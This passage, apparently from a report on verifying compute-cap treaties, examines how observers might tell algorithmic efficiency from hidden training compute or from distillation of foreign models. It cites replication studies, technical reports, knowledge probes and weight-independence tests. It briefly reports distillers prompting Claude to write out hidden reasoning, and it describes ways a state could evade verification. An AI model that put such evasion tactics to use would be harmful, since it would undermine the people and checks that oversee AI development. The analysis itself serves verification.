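Gundlach and colleagues estimate that methods improved 3,360-fold at 2023 budgets but only about 20-fold at 10^16 FLOP over the same period. A state limited to small runs would therefore gain much less from the field's discoveries than the headline rates suggest. If it showed a model that matched the frontier, better methods would be a weak explanation, and hidden compute or copying would become more likely. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme version, in which better algorithms add nothing until the developer has enough training compute to use them. It also calls the evidence for scale-dependence conclusive, which is too strong for a result that rests on such a long extrapolation.

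The state in the invented case declared 10^25 FLOP, which is nearly 800 times the 2023 budget in the study and a tenth of what the foreign runs used, so it is not small in this sense. If an innovation's value doubles with each tenfold increase in compute, as the transformer's did, it would be worth about half as much at the state's scale as at the scale of the foreign runs. That difference would matter in a close case but would not rule out an innocent explanation.

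A treaty that caps training compute would slow any progress in methods that depends on scale. All the yearly rates come from a time when developers' compute was growing about fourfold a year, and some of what looks like new ideas may be two old ideas helping more at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues show how much this can distort a rate. Measured against LSTMs, a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers improves by 63 per cent a year, but measured against ordinary transformers it doesn't improve at all, because its advantage over them stays at a factor of about 2. If observers kept lowering E at the old rate under a cap, they would excuse states that were cheating.

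### Whether finding new methods takes much compute

A capped state might still discover a better method if small experiments were enough to find it, but there is little evidence on whether they are. Epoch AI reports that Alex Paino, who helped to pre-train GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations look good at small scale and fail at large scale. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes other innovations that brought little benefit, or did harm, until developers scaled them up.

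The transformer's exponents show that a small test of a new method could be badly misleading. Suppose a new method improves on today's as the transformer improved on the LSTM, and cuts the compute needed by a factor of 10 at 10^26 FLOP. At 10^22 FLOP it would need about 30 per cent more compute than the old method, so a laboratory that tested it only at that size would probably drop it. This suggests that gaining a tenfold lead would often require large experiments.

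On the other hand, Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight V100s, an Nvidia chip from 2017, and still detected the difference in slope. A laboratory that compares slopes, instead of results at one size, might recognise a promising method with little compute. But Gundlach and colleagues already knew which two designs to compare, and a laboratory searching for something new might have to try hundreds.

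If a treaty counts development compute, a laboratory that claims an extraordinary method should also have declared the experiments behind it.

### Two years without new data

Suppose observers know that a foreign model took 10^26 FLOP to train, but don't learn the training compute of any other model for the next two years. They can estimate how much compute the same capability should need later by dividing 10^26 FLOP by the yearly rate of improvement once for each year that has passed.

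| Yearly reduction | After one year (FLOP) | After two years (FLOP) | Time until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| 20-fold | 5.0 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^23 | 9 months |

After two years, the plausible values run from 2.5 × 10^23 to 1.1 × 10^25, a 44-fold range. At the slowest rate, a state that declares 10^25 has declared about 10 per cent less than it needed, which is far too small a gap to support an accusation. At 20-fold a year, it has declared forty times what it needed. Epoch AI's 80 per cent interval of 2- to 50-fold a year widens the range to between 4 × 10^22 and 2.5 × 10^25. The declaration would look clearly too low only near the bottom of that interval. None of these figures yet includes any private advantage the developer may have.

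In the invented case, the state's laboratory matches something foreign developers have already done, so the faster catch-up rates apply. They are probably somewhat too fast, because part of catch-up comes from training on other models' outputs (distillation), which premise (4) rules out. Ho and colleagues got about 5-fold when they included models they knew to be distilled and 6-fold when they left them out, but developers often don't disclose distillation, so we can't tell from this comparison how much it contributes.

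A state could also hide a tenfold overrun by holding back the finished model until its false declaration would look normal to anyone who tested the model. This would take nine months at the fastest of the three rates, or about two years at the slowest.

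## Telling a better method from hidden compute

Published rates of progress are too uncertain to settle an accusation, so observers would need some other way to tell whether a developer has an unusually good method. Imagine two laboratories whose models get the same scores and which both declare 10^25 FLOP. The inventor really did use 10^25, with a method ten times as efficient as anyone else's. The hider used 10^26 with ordinary methods. If both follow Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, they compare like this:

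| | Inventor | Hider |
|---|---|---|
| Declared compute (FLOP) | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| Actual compute (FLOP) | 10^25 | 10^26 |
| Parameters | 290 billion | 910 billion |
| Training tokens | 5.8 trillion | 18 trillion |
| H100 chips for a 90-day run at 40% utilisation | 3,250 | 32,500 |

Counting the chips in use would settle the question, but capability inference is for cases in which nobody can count them. If the hider published its weights, the model would look far too large for the declared compute. A careful hider would avoid this by training a 290-billion-parameter model on 58 trillion tokens, which would use its compute a little less efficiently but match the size of the inventor's model. The remaining difference is the inventor's method, and five kinds of evidence might show whether such a method exists.

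### Others reproduce the recipe

If the inventor publishes its method, other laboratories can try it and see whether they get the same gain. A recipe that the hider made up would fail. The best real example is R1, whose compute DeepSeek's critics thought it was concealing. Along with the weights, DeepSeek published its reinforcement-learning procedure, called GRPO. The model writes a group of answers to each question, a program marks them, and each answer i gets an adjusted reward:

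A_i = (r_i − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

Here r is the raw reward, for instance 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and the others less likely.

*100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) points out that DeepSeek's disclosure left out the training data and many of the settings, so replicators had to find their own.

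The closest like-for-like test came about two months after R1, from the Chinese company StepFun and Tsinghua University. DeepSeek had also applied its recipe to Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, and Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) started from the same model in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*. They used about 129,000 problems, a simple reward for correct answers and PPO, an older training algorithm. Their model scored 48.1 per cent on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and 55.5 per cent on GPQA Diamond, compared with 47.0 and 55.0 for DeepSeek's version. They stress that they needed only a tenth of the training steps, but each step used 8,192 answers, whereas DeepSeek reports 512 per step for R1-Zero itself, so fewer steps don't show that they used less compute.

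Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleRL-Zoo*, tried the recipe on ten open models from several families, training each on only about 8,000 problems. These are some of their results, in per cent. The average covers six mathematics tests, and the AIME figures are means over 32 attempts.

| Starting model | Average before | Average after | AIME before | AIME after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 5.3 | 18.6 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
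| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.6 | 22.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 27.6 | 49.6 | 0.5 | 13.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45.9 | 61.9 | 4.5 | 27.2 |

These results make it hard to argue that R1's reasoning must have come from a huge hidden run, since outsiders got large gains from modest runs. But they don't confirm DeepSeek's whole declaration, because repeating the reinforcement learning on other models doesn't test how much compute went into V3, the model DeepSeek started from. V3 took nearly all of the declared compute, and the recipe depends on a strong starting model, since the weaker models learned almost nothing about the hardest problems. Checking V3's compute would require repeating its pre-training, which would cost millions of dollars and need data that DeepSeek has not released.

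Many projects described as R1 replications are also no use for this test. Most of the datasets of worked solutions in Zhang and colleagues' list contain solutions written by R1. A model trained on them learns from R1's answers, which R1 would produce equally well whether or not DeepSeek had hidden compute.

Even a true replication can mislead, because the starting model may already have had the ability that the method seems to add. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B random rewards, which carry no information about the right answer. Its score on 500 problems from the MATH benchmark still rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse. This may be partly because Qwen had memorised the test. Given the first 60 per cent of each problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6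 per cent of the problems, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) finds that much of the apparent gain came from the model adapting to the prompt format. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports a similar pattern for the newer Qwen3-8B. Researchers have not agreed on an explanation.

A replication is much more convincing if it includes a run with random rewards, starting models from several families, and problems newer than any of those models. Hu and colleagues' model scored 36.0 per cent on the 2025 AIME, which took place after Alibaba had released Qwen2.5, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain the score. Zeng and colleagues' results for Mistral Small are also stronger evidence than their results for Qwen.

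### The method spreads

If a method really saves compute, rivals should adopt it and spend their own money on it. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention is an example. As a language model writes, it stores intermediate results for earlier tokens so that it does not have to recompute them. Latent attention compresses these results, which cuts the memory needed by about 93 per cent, according to Patel and colleagues. DeepSeek introduced it in V2 in May 2024 and kept it in V3. In July 2025, *Kimi K2* described a model with the same form of attention and the same number of layers as V3.

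Moonshot also adopted DeepSeek's design of many small experts and increased their number. V3 sends each token to 8 of 256 experts, K2 to 8 of 384, and Kimi K3 to 16 of 896. By the parameter rule, K2's final run took slightly less compute than V3's, but K2 scored 75.1 per cent on GPQA Diamond, compared with 68.4 for DeepSeek's updated V3 of March 2025. So a rival using DeepSeek's design got a better model with about the same declared compute, as one would expect if the design worked.

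R1's training method spread much faster. Zhang and colleagues list 15 models that other groups trained with similar reinforcement learning within about a hundred days, including one from the phone maker Xiaomi. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, calls R1's method the de facto reference for this kind of training.

A method's adoption by other developers is weaker evidence than it looks, however. Latent attention is popular mainly because it makes a finished model cheaper to run, so its popularity does not show that it saves much training compute. Moonshot also changed several other things, including the training text and the rule for adjusting the weights, so DeepSeek's design can't account for all of K2's improvement. Both companies reported their own token counts, and the comparison would look the same if both had understated them by the same factor.

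Patel and colleagues expected Western laboratories to copy any published DeepSeek improvement "almost immediately", but outsiders can't easily tell from the closed laboratories' products whether they did. The evidence can also arrive slowly. Fourteen months passed between V2 and K2, a long time to leave an accusation between governments unresolved.

### Small comparisons in the technical report

Developers usually compare a new method with an old one on small models before a full training run, and they often publish the results. Observers can check whether the published gains add up to the advantage the developer would need without hidden compute. For example, Moonshot trained small models with different degrees of sparsity (the total number of experts divided by the number each token uses). To reach a loss of 1.5, a sparsity of 8 took 1.69 times as much compute as a sparsity of 48, and a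 sparsity of 32 took 1.15 times as much. V3 has a sparsity of 32 and K2 has 48, so this change should have saved Moonshot only about 13 per cent of the compute relative to V3.

This test is better for identifying an inadequate explanation than for confirming a good one. A laboratory would need between four and five independent gains of 1.69 to reach a factor of ten. It would probably need more, because Gundlach and colleagues found that gains usually overlap. If the inventor's report described only one or two such improvements, observers could reasonably say that these don't explain the result. The same check applies to smaller claims, such as Moonshot's 2.5-fold efficiency gain for K3.

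But the developer runs these comparisons and chooses which to publish. It can make a method look good by comparing it with a badly tuned baseline. DeepSeek's V2 paper reported that latent attention also produced better models than the usual alternatives. Epoch AI thought this might partly explain V3's quality but was unsure how far to trust the results. Improvements in data may not appear in such comparisons.

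Outsiders could repeat many of these experiments cheaply. Moonshot's sparsity experiments used roughly 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP each. At the 7 million dollars per 10^25 FLOP that Erben and colleagues cite, the larger ones would cost about 700 dollars each, and fifty of them about 35,000. Scale is a harder problem, because K2's training run was about 3,000 times as large as the biggest of these experiments. They would therefore understate a gain that grows with scale and overstate one that fails at scale. Moonshot itself saw a warning of such trouble when it tried its chosen update rule on a test model with 53 billion parameters. Some internal values grew to a level that usually makes training unstable, and Moonshot devised a fix before it trained K2.

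### Facts and reasoning

Even if the developer publishes nothing, the model's answers may help distinguish a better method from hidden compute. Better methods can produce strong reasoning with fewer parameters, but storing obscure facts still takes parameters. If a developer with a better method trained a smaller model than a developer hiding compute, the smaller model should answer fewer questions about obscure facts correctly at the same level of reasoning.

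*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) provides the best evidence for this difference. Li compiled 1,400 factual questions, mostly from public databases, ranging from well-known facts to the research topics of little-cited computer scientists, and compared the scores of 93 open models with their size. Each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points. Among models of a given size, scores rose by only 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, while scores on GPQA Diamond rose by about 2 points a month. One would therefore expect a better method to produce a surprisingly high GPQA score but ordinary factual recall.

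The measurement is too imprecise for the invented case. The hider's model would have 3.2 times as many parameters as the inventor's and would score about 8 points higher on Li's questions. But Li's 90 per cent interval for a model's size is also a factor of about 3.2 either way, so the true difference would lie at the edge of the error for a single model. A careful hider would keep the model small, making the difference even smaller.

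Recall also depends on things other than size. Li estimates about 1.3 trillion parameters for Claude Opus 4.6 but only 236 billion for Opus 4.8, and attributes the drop to the newer model's tendency to decline to answer. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 17 points higher when it could reason before answering, which would raise the method's estimate of its size twelvefold. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) tests 38 models and finds that recall depends on both the number of parameters and how much of the training data covers a topic.

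Rewording the training text is another method that can improve a model without making it larger. When Moonshot trained an early version of K2 on the same text ten times, the model correctly answered 23.8 per cent of the questions in SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. When Moonshot used ten rewritten versions of the text instead, the score was 28.9 per cent.

Some better methods also make a model larger. K2 has more experts than V3 but still uses only eight at a time, so it has 54 per cent more parameters in total, although it took slightly less compute to train. Li finds that recall rises with total parameters, so an observer who treated recall as a sign of compute would probably conclude, wrongly, that K2 took more compute than V3.

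### Timing

A sudden improvement is more suspicious when only one developer makes it than when several do at about the same time. DeepSeek's R1 was part of a wider advance. OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, Google released a reasoning model in December, and R1 followed in January 2025. Patel and colleagues thought Google's model was roughly as good as R1, though Google had published only three benchmark results. They thought DeepSeek had progressed quickly because reasoning training was new and still offered large gains for little compute. Epoch AI thought DeepSeek was about six months behind the leading American laboratories in the efficiency of its methods, and neither account requires a large secret run.

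However, timing is a poor guide for judging the first developer to make an advance. Anyone who treated a lone jump in capability as suspicious would have suspected OpenAI in September 2024, and the inventor in the thought experiment is also alone until someone else finds its method. Simultaneous progress doesn't prove honesty either. A developer with hidden compute could wait to release its model until a year when everyone improves, or several developers could have trained on the same foreign model's answers.

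### Why disclosure matters so much

Nobody can reproduce a recipe or check small comparisons unless the developer publishes them, and rivals can't deliberately adopt a method they don't know. If a developer with a better method publishes nothing, observers have only the model's recall and the timing of its release, which are the two weakest of the five kinds of evidence. That developer then looks much the same to them as one hiding compute.

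Publication helps tell the two apart because a developer hiding compute has no method with a tenfold gain to publish, and a false one would fail when others tried it. But an honest developer has to publish all the data and settings that its method depends on. Otherwise, replications may fail and the developer will look like a fraud.

Laboratories have good commercial reasons for secrecy, which is a fair reason not to treat silence as a sign of guilt. A company that spends years finding a better method does not want its competitors to have it. Epoch AI suggests that OpenAI may keep its models' written reasoning secret because a limited number of examples is enough to teach another model to reason. But since honest laboratories will often be silent too, observers still can't tell whether a laboratory has found a better method or is hiding compute.

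A treaty that capped training compute would make secrecy more valuable, because better methods would be one of the main ways left to get ahead. A state that published a tenfold improvement would let every rival do with 10^25 FLOP what used to take 10^26. The state might agree to let a neutral laboratory test its method in confidence. A trial run of 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the declared size, would cost about 700,000 dollars at the same rate as before. A state could easily afford that, but it would have to trust the laboratory to keep the method secret.

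### When both explanations are true

A laboratory may both invent a better method and hide compute. Suppose it secretly uses 9 × 10^25 FLOP on experiments, finds a method that is ten times as efficient, and then trains its final model with 10^25 FLOP, which it declares. Others can reproduce the method, rivals adopt it, and the small comparisons confirm the gain. This evidence correctly shows that the method works, but not how much compute the laboratory used to find it.

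If the treaty counts development compute, undeclared experiments to find a better method are as large a violation as a hidden training run, and much harder to detect. A rival that adopts a finished design such as DeepSeek's latent attention doesn't have to repeat the experiments behind it, so the rival's compute use doesn't show how much DeepSeek needed to develop it. Technical reports help little, because they mostly describe the experiments that succeeded, and the failed ones may have used far more compute.

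## Distillation from foreign models as a source of capability

The laboratory in the invented case could match foreign models on a tenth of the compute, without a better method or a hidden training run, if it trained its model on those models' answers. Premise (4) rules this out. A government that accused a Chinese developer of undeclared training today would struggle to defend that premise, because American AI companies say that Chinese developers have been training their own models on the answers of American ones on a large scale.

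### Learning through an interface

In its original sense, distillation needs more than a commercial AI service provides. Instead of learning only which token came next in a text, the student learns to match the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next token. Its training minimises

loss = −Σ p(a) · log q(a)

where p(a) is the teacher's probability for token a, q(a) is the student's, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. One explanation for why this works is that the probabilities also show which wrong tokens were nearly right.

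Nathan Lambert, who has worked on the open Olmo models of the American institute Ai2, points out in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (Interconnects, 2026) that commercial interfaces don't return these probabilities. People now use "distillation" for a simpler method. The developer collects prompts, sends them to the teacher, discards the bad answers and trains its own model to predict the good ones token by token, as it would with any other text.

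The reasoning a model writes before its answer is especially valuable, because the student model can learn the steps as well as the answer. Providers often hide it for that reason, and distillers try to get around the restriction. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek prompted Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step.

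A teacher can also grade the student's answers against a list of criteria, and the scores then serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert doubts that Chinese laboratories do much of this with the strongest American models, because model graders are messy and the cost would be too high. R1-Zero's training produced about 5.3 million answers to grade. Anthropic counted about 150,000 exchanges between DeepSeek and Claude for all purposes, enough to grade less than 3 per cent of a run that size.

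### Copying the weights

A developer that copies another model's weights skips pre-training. Often it has permission. DeepSeek, for example, disclosed that it built its small distilled models on open weights from Alibaba and Meta. Others have copied without credit. In 2024, a group that included Stanford students released Llama3-V, an image-reading model that turned out to be a lightly altered copy of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, from a Chinese team linked to Tsinghua University. A developer might also steal weights that were never public, and then only the victim would have the original to compare with the copy.

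An inspector can account for copied weights more easily than for distillation. A developer that starts from a model trained with 10^25 FLOP has saved 10^25 FLOP. A collection of a model's answers has no such obvious equivalent in compute, so researchers have to measure how much training on them improves the student model.

### How much compute distillation saves

The first careful tests were discouraging. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations and answers from public sources. In blind comparisons, crowd workers rated about 70 per cent of the best imitator's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on benchmarks of knowledge, factual recall and coding, the imitators scored no higher than their starting models, and sometimes lower.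 They had picked up ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style but not its knowledge. Using a larger starting model helped much more than adding imitation data.

Distillation worked better in a narrower experiment, in which Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write about 6,000 question-and-answer pairs in the style of one factual benchmark. A model trained on these pairs quickly approached ChatGPT's score on that benchmark.

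By 2025, developers had much stronger starting models, and teacher models that wrote out long solutions. For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) gathered 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics and science, and selected 1,000 that were difficult and varied. A Google Gemini model supplied the reasoning and answers. Training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these 1,000 examples took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips. The table compares the resulting model's scores, in per cent, with those of other student models built on versions of Qwen2.5-32B.

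| Model | Teacher | Examples | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | – | – | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| Sky-T1 | QwQ-32B-Preview | 17,000 | 43.3 | 82.4 | 56.8 |
| s1 | Gemini | 1,000 | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| s1, made to think longer | Gemini | 1,000 | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| Bespoke-32B | R1 | 17,000 | 63.3 | 93.0 | 58.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | R1 | 800,000 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |

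The AIME has only 30 problems, so s1's improvement to 50 per cent amounts to seven more correct answers, which is still a striking gain from so little training. An automated grader accepted only 53.6 per cent of the 1,000 solutions, and training on the full set of 59,000 brought no substantial benefit over the smaller set. The training probably taught the student to work through problems at length, using mathematics it had already learned in pre-training.

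DeepSeek's larger effort also took little compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that the 800,000 examples contain about 4 billion tokens. By the parameter rule, training a 32-billion-parameter student on them takes 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP per pass. Pre-training the student had taken about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, if Alibaba used as much text as it did for its 72-billion-parameter model, so each pass used about a 4,500th as much compute. The distilled model scored 13 points higher on GPQA Diamond than Alibaba's own version. At Denain's rate of 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, an inspector would attribute that gain to twelve times the compute and estimate about 4 × 10^25 FLOP. Some of the gain comes from longer answers, as it did for OpenAI's o1, but the inspector's estimate would still be far too high.

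Training on a teacher's solutions made a large difference. Hu and colleagues replicated R1's reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-32B without such solutions and reached 48.1 per cent on the same AIME, while a model of the same size trained on R1's solutions reached 72.6 per cent. Epoch AI writes that DeepSeek trained these students on R1's full output probabilities, but Muennighoff and colleagues describe ordinary training on written examples, which agrees with DeepSeek's own account. If DeepSeek used only written examples, anyone who could see a closed model's reasoning could train a student the same way through that model's interface.

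Smaller students benefit less from distillation, and how much less depends on the test. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student scored 92.8 per cent on MATH, close to R1's 97.3, but only 49.1 on GPQA Diamond, where R1 scored 71.5. Epoch finds that distillation cut the pre-training compute needed for a given MATH score by multiple orders of magnitude, but only several-fold for GPQA. An inspector who relied on mathematics scores would therefore be at particular risk of mistaking a distilled model for the product of a huge training run.

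All these students started from pre-trained models, but distillation can also replace part of pre-training itself. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) measured how well this works by training teachers and students of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens, giving the students the teachers' full probabilities. When the teacher already existed, a student usually reached a lower loss than it would have through ordinary training with the same compute. But this advantage disappeared once the student's training compute passed a threshold, which was higher for larger students. A better teacher could also produce a worse student, because a weak student can't imitate a much stronger model.

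Their most important result for a treaty is that ordinary training always did better when the developer also had to train the teacher and wanted only one student. Distillation therefore saves compute for the student's developer because someone else has already trained the teacher, but it doesn't reduce the total compute needed to create one capable model from scratch.

These results cover small models, probability-based distillation and the prediction of text. None measures the gain for a large Chinese developer that buys written answers from an American service. In April 2026, Epoch AI judged that distillation probably shrinks a tenfold compute disadvantage by a factor of several but doesn't eliminate it. Epoch admits the evidence is thin. One example is Olmo 3, which beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training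 method.

To account for this, observers could also divide by a factor d for the compute saved by distillation, so the developer needed at least E/(k × d). In the invented case, the declared 10^25 FLOP is enough if distillation cuts the compute needed fourfold and the developer's methods are 2.5 times as good as the known ones. But observers must avoid counting the same saving twice. The fast catch-up rates from the earlier section on better methods already include some distilled models, and the reference models used to estimate E may too. Lambert reports in Interconnects' *The distillation panic* that Nvidia's recent Nemotron models learned largely from Chinese open-weight ones. Elon Musk answered "Partly" when a lawyer asked him in court whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology.

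### What the American companies have disclosed

OpenAI began raising the matter privately soon after DeepSeek released R1, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). In a memo to the US House select committee on China on 12 February 2026, it accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models and said it had detected "new, obfuscated methods" for evading its defences. The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026) reports that the memo also covered other Chinese companies and university laboratories.

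On 23 February, Anthropic published more specific figures, saying that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The token ranges below are based on Lambert's guess of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange.

| Company | Exchanges | Main targets | Tokens, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding, tool use | 130–325 billion |
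| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, coding, computer use, vision | 34–85 billion |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, politically safe answers | 1.5–4 billion |

Anthropic said it had traced the accounts through internet addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. For Moonshot, the request data matched the public profiles of senior staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

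These details make the accusation plausible, but nobody outside Anthropic can check it against the company's records. The counts could also be too high or too low, because the resellers who provided access to Claude mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Anthropic can't see what happened to the answers, so it doesn't know how many were used for training or which models were trained on them.

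Both companies also have an interest in the outcome. They compete with the developers they accuse, and Anthropic used its disclosure to argue for export controls, which it has long supported. It said that people who didn't know about distillation would wrongly take Chinese progress as proof that the controls don't work.

The American government has also made the accusation. In a memo of 23 April 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, described industrial-scale distillation campaigns originating mainly in China. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, quotes the memo's claim that the resulting models "do not replicate the full performance of the original" but look comparable on selected benchmarks. Lebovic argues that the claim was no longer always true, and gives the cyber skills of the Chinese model GLM 5.1 as a counterexample.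 Another accusation followed in July, against Moonshot over Kimi K3.

Anthropic says that the Chinese laboratories' advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. If so, those advances are weaker evidence of undeclared training. The US government would also find it hard to convince a treaty body that a Chinese model needed a large secret training run while American companies were saying that the model was trained on outputs from theirs.

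### How much of Chinese performance it explains

None of the disclosures includes an estimate of how much worse the Chinese models would be without training on American models' answers. Most people who have tried to judge this think the effect is real but limited.

Lambert calls DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible for a model of its size. He thinks the amounts attributed to Moonshot and MiniMax could meaningfully improve their models' post-training, since Olmo 3 used a comparable dataset of only 20 billion tokens. But he doesn't consider distillation a crucial factor, partly because answers from a strong teacher model sometimes make the student model worse. In a later post, he argues that its importance is falling. Worked solutions from a foreign model help most when a developer enters a new subject, and the developer still has to do a lot of filtering and reinforcement learning afterwards.

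The number of exchanges is a poor measure of their value. Muennighoff and colleagues got a large gain from training Qwen2.5 on 1,000 examples, and DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges could contain nearly as many tokens as the whole dataset it used to distil R1. A better reason to think that Claude helped DeepSeek only a little is that DeepSeek already had a strong reasoning model, which would learn much less from additional worked mathematics than Qwen2.5 did.

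Beren Millidge (2026) argues in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* that Chinese progress would continue without American models. Developers mainly use distilled answers to get reinforcement learning started, he writes, and the big gains come afterwards, when the model learns from its own attempts. A developer without a teacher model can have its own model attempt each problem many times and train on the correct solutions, which takes more compute but works. It could also hire human experts to write solutions, as American laboratories do through companies such as Scale and Surge. Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* similarly expects that losing access to American models would be a temporary setback, mainly for the smaller independent laboratories.

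These sceptics have a stake in distillation. Millidge says that his company, Zyphra, also distils from other models, and Lambert has built open models that depend on the practice and worries that Congress might restrict it. Still, DeepSeek's R1-Zero supports their main point. Starting without worked examples, it learned to reason through reinforcement learning. This took 101,000 chip-hours, less than 4 per cent of the number used to train V3.

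This comparison also suggests a limit on the distillation excuse. A developer that buys reasoning examples saves, at most, the compute it would have needed to produce the same ability itself. If a method that needs little compute is widely known, as one has been since R1, the saving is small compared with pre-training, even if the examples greatly raise the model's scores. An inspector whose reference models already include good reasoning training should therefore allow a smaller d than one who uses older models. The saving could be larger for skills that still take a lot of reinforcement learning, such as using a computer for long tasks, which was among the skills Moonshot was seeking from Claude.

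### Testing where a model came from

Observers who can't see a provider's records might look for signs of the teacher model in the student model. The crudest sign is a model giving another model's name as its own. After DeepSeek released V3, users found that it sometimes said it was ChatGPT, and several later Chinese models have said they were Claude. Lambert attributes this to training on worked answers that include the teacher's name.

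But such text is also common on the web. In the *Nature* version of its R1 paper, DeepSeek said that the web pages used in pre-training contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that V3 might have learned from them indirectly. It denied deliberately adding such material in the final stage of pre-training. Millidge doubts Microsoft's claim that it trained a reasoning model without any other model's reasoning, because so much of that reasoning is now online. A careful distiller can also delete the teacher's name from the data. The test is therefore likely to flag careless or innocent developers and miss careful ones.

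Another test compares models' writing habits. Analysts count the words and phrases that each model uses unusually often and arrange the models in a family tree by similarity. Epoch AI says such a tree could suggest that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Gemini's, but it is unsure how much weight to give this evidence. It has also heard suggestions that Anthropic's models learned from DeepSeek's.

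No one has established error rates for this kind of test, since that would require many models whose teachers are known for certain. Suppose it flagged 90 per cent of distilled models and, because of shared web text, 30 per cent of the others. If half of all models were distilled, a quarter of those flagged would be false positives. Even a correct positive result would show only that the model had learned something from the teacher, and would not give a value for d.

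Evidence of copied weights can be much stronger than evidence of distillation. Llama3-V could read ancient characters on bamboo slips from Tsinghua's collection, and it made the same mistakes as a Chinese team's model. The team had photographed and labelled the slips but never published the data, so it is hard to think of an innocent explanation. Two of Llama3-V's creators apologised and withdrew it.

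If both models have open weights, analysts can compare the weights directly. In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI compared Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B by measuring how widely the attention weights vary in each layer. The resulting layer-by-layer profiles had a correlation of 0.927, and HonestAGI concluded that Huawei had expanded Qwen's weights into a larger model and trained it further. Huawei denied building Pangu on another company's model and said it had trained Pangu on its own Ascend chips.

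How strongly a correlation of 0.927 suggests copying, which is not the same as a 92.7 per cent chance of it, depends on how often models with separate origins reach the same figure. Similar designs may well produce similar profiles. If the accusation was right, Huawei saved roughly 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP by reusing Alibaba's pre-training, again assuming that Alibaba used the same amount of text for its smaller models.

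*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of whether two models are related, with a known rate of false alarms. Each layer of a model contains thousands of units in an arbitrary order. If two models began from separate random values, unit 5 in one should be no more similar to unit 5 in the other than to any other unit there. The test measures the similarity of the two models, shuffles the units of one at random and measures again. If the original order gives a closer match than all of 99 shuffles, the chance of this happening with unrelated models is 1 per cent, and more shuffles can lower it further. Zhu and colleagues correctly identified every related pair among 210 pairs of open models. Someone who wanted to hide a copy could shuffle its units without changing how the model behaves, so the researchers also developed a version that first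 works out which units correspond. That version does not guarantee an exact rate of false alarms.

The weight tests don't help detect distillation through an interface, because a student that learned only from the teacher's text started from its own random weights, and its final weights will look unrelated to the teacher's. The tests also require the teacher's weights, which OpenAI and Anthropic keep secret.

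### Whose compute is it?

If a developer has distilled a foreign model, it isn't obvious what its declaration should include. Epoch AI distinguishes the compute for training the student, for training the teacher and for producing the teacher's outputs. With Busbridge and colleagues' formula, simplified by the parameter rule, the total is

F ≈ 6·N_S·D_S + a·2·N_T·D_S + b·6·N_T·D_T

N_S and N_T are the parameter counts of the student and the teacher, D_S is the number of tokens on which the student learns from the teacher, and D_T is the number on which the teacher trained. Under a given counting rule, a is 1 if the rule includes the teacher's outputs, and b is 1 if it includes the teacher's training. Each is otherwise 0. If the student learns from the teacher on only part of its data, the middle term covers only that part.

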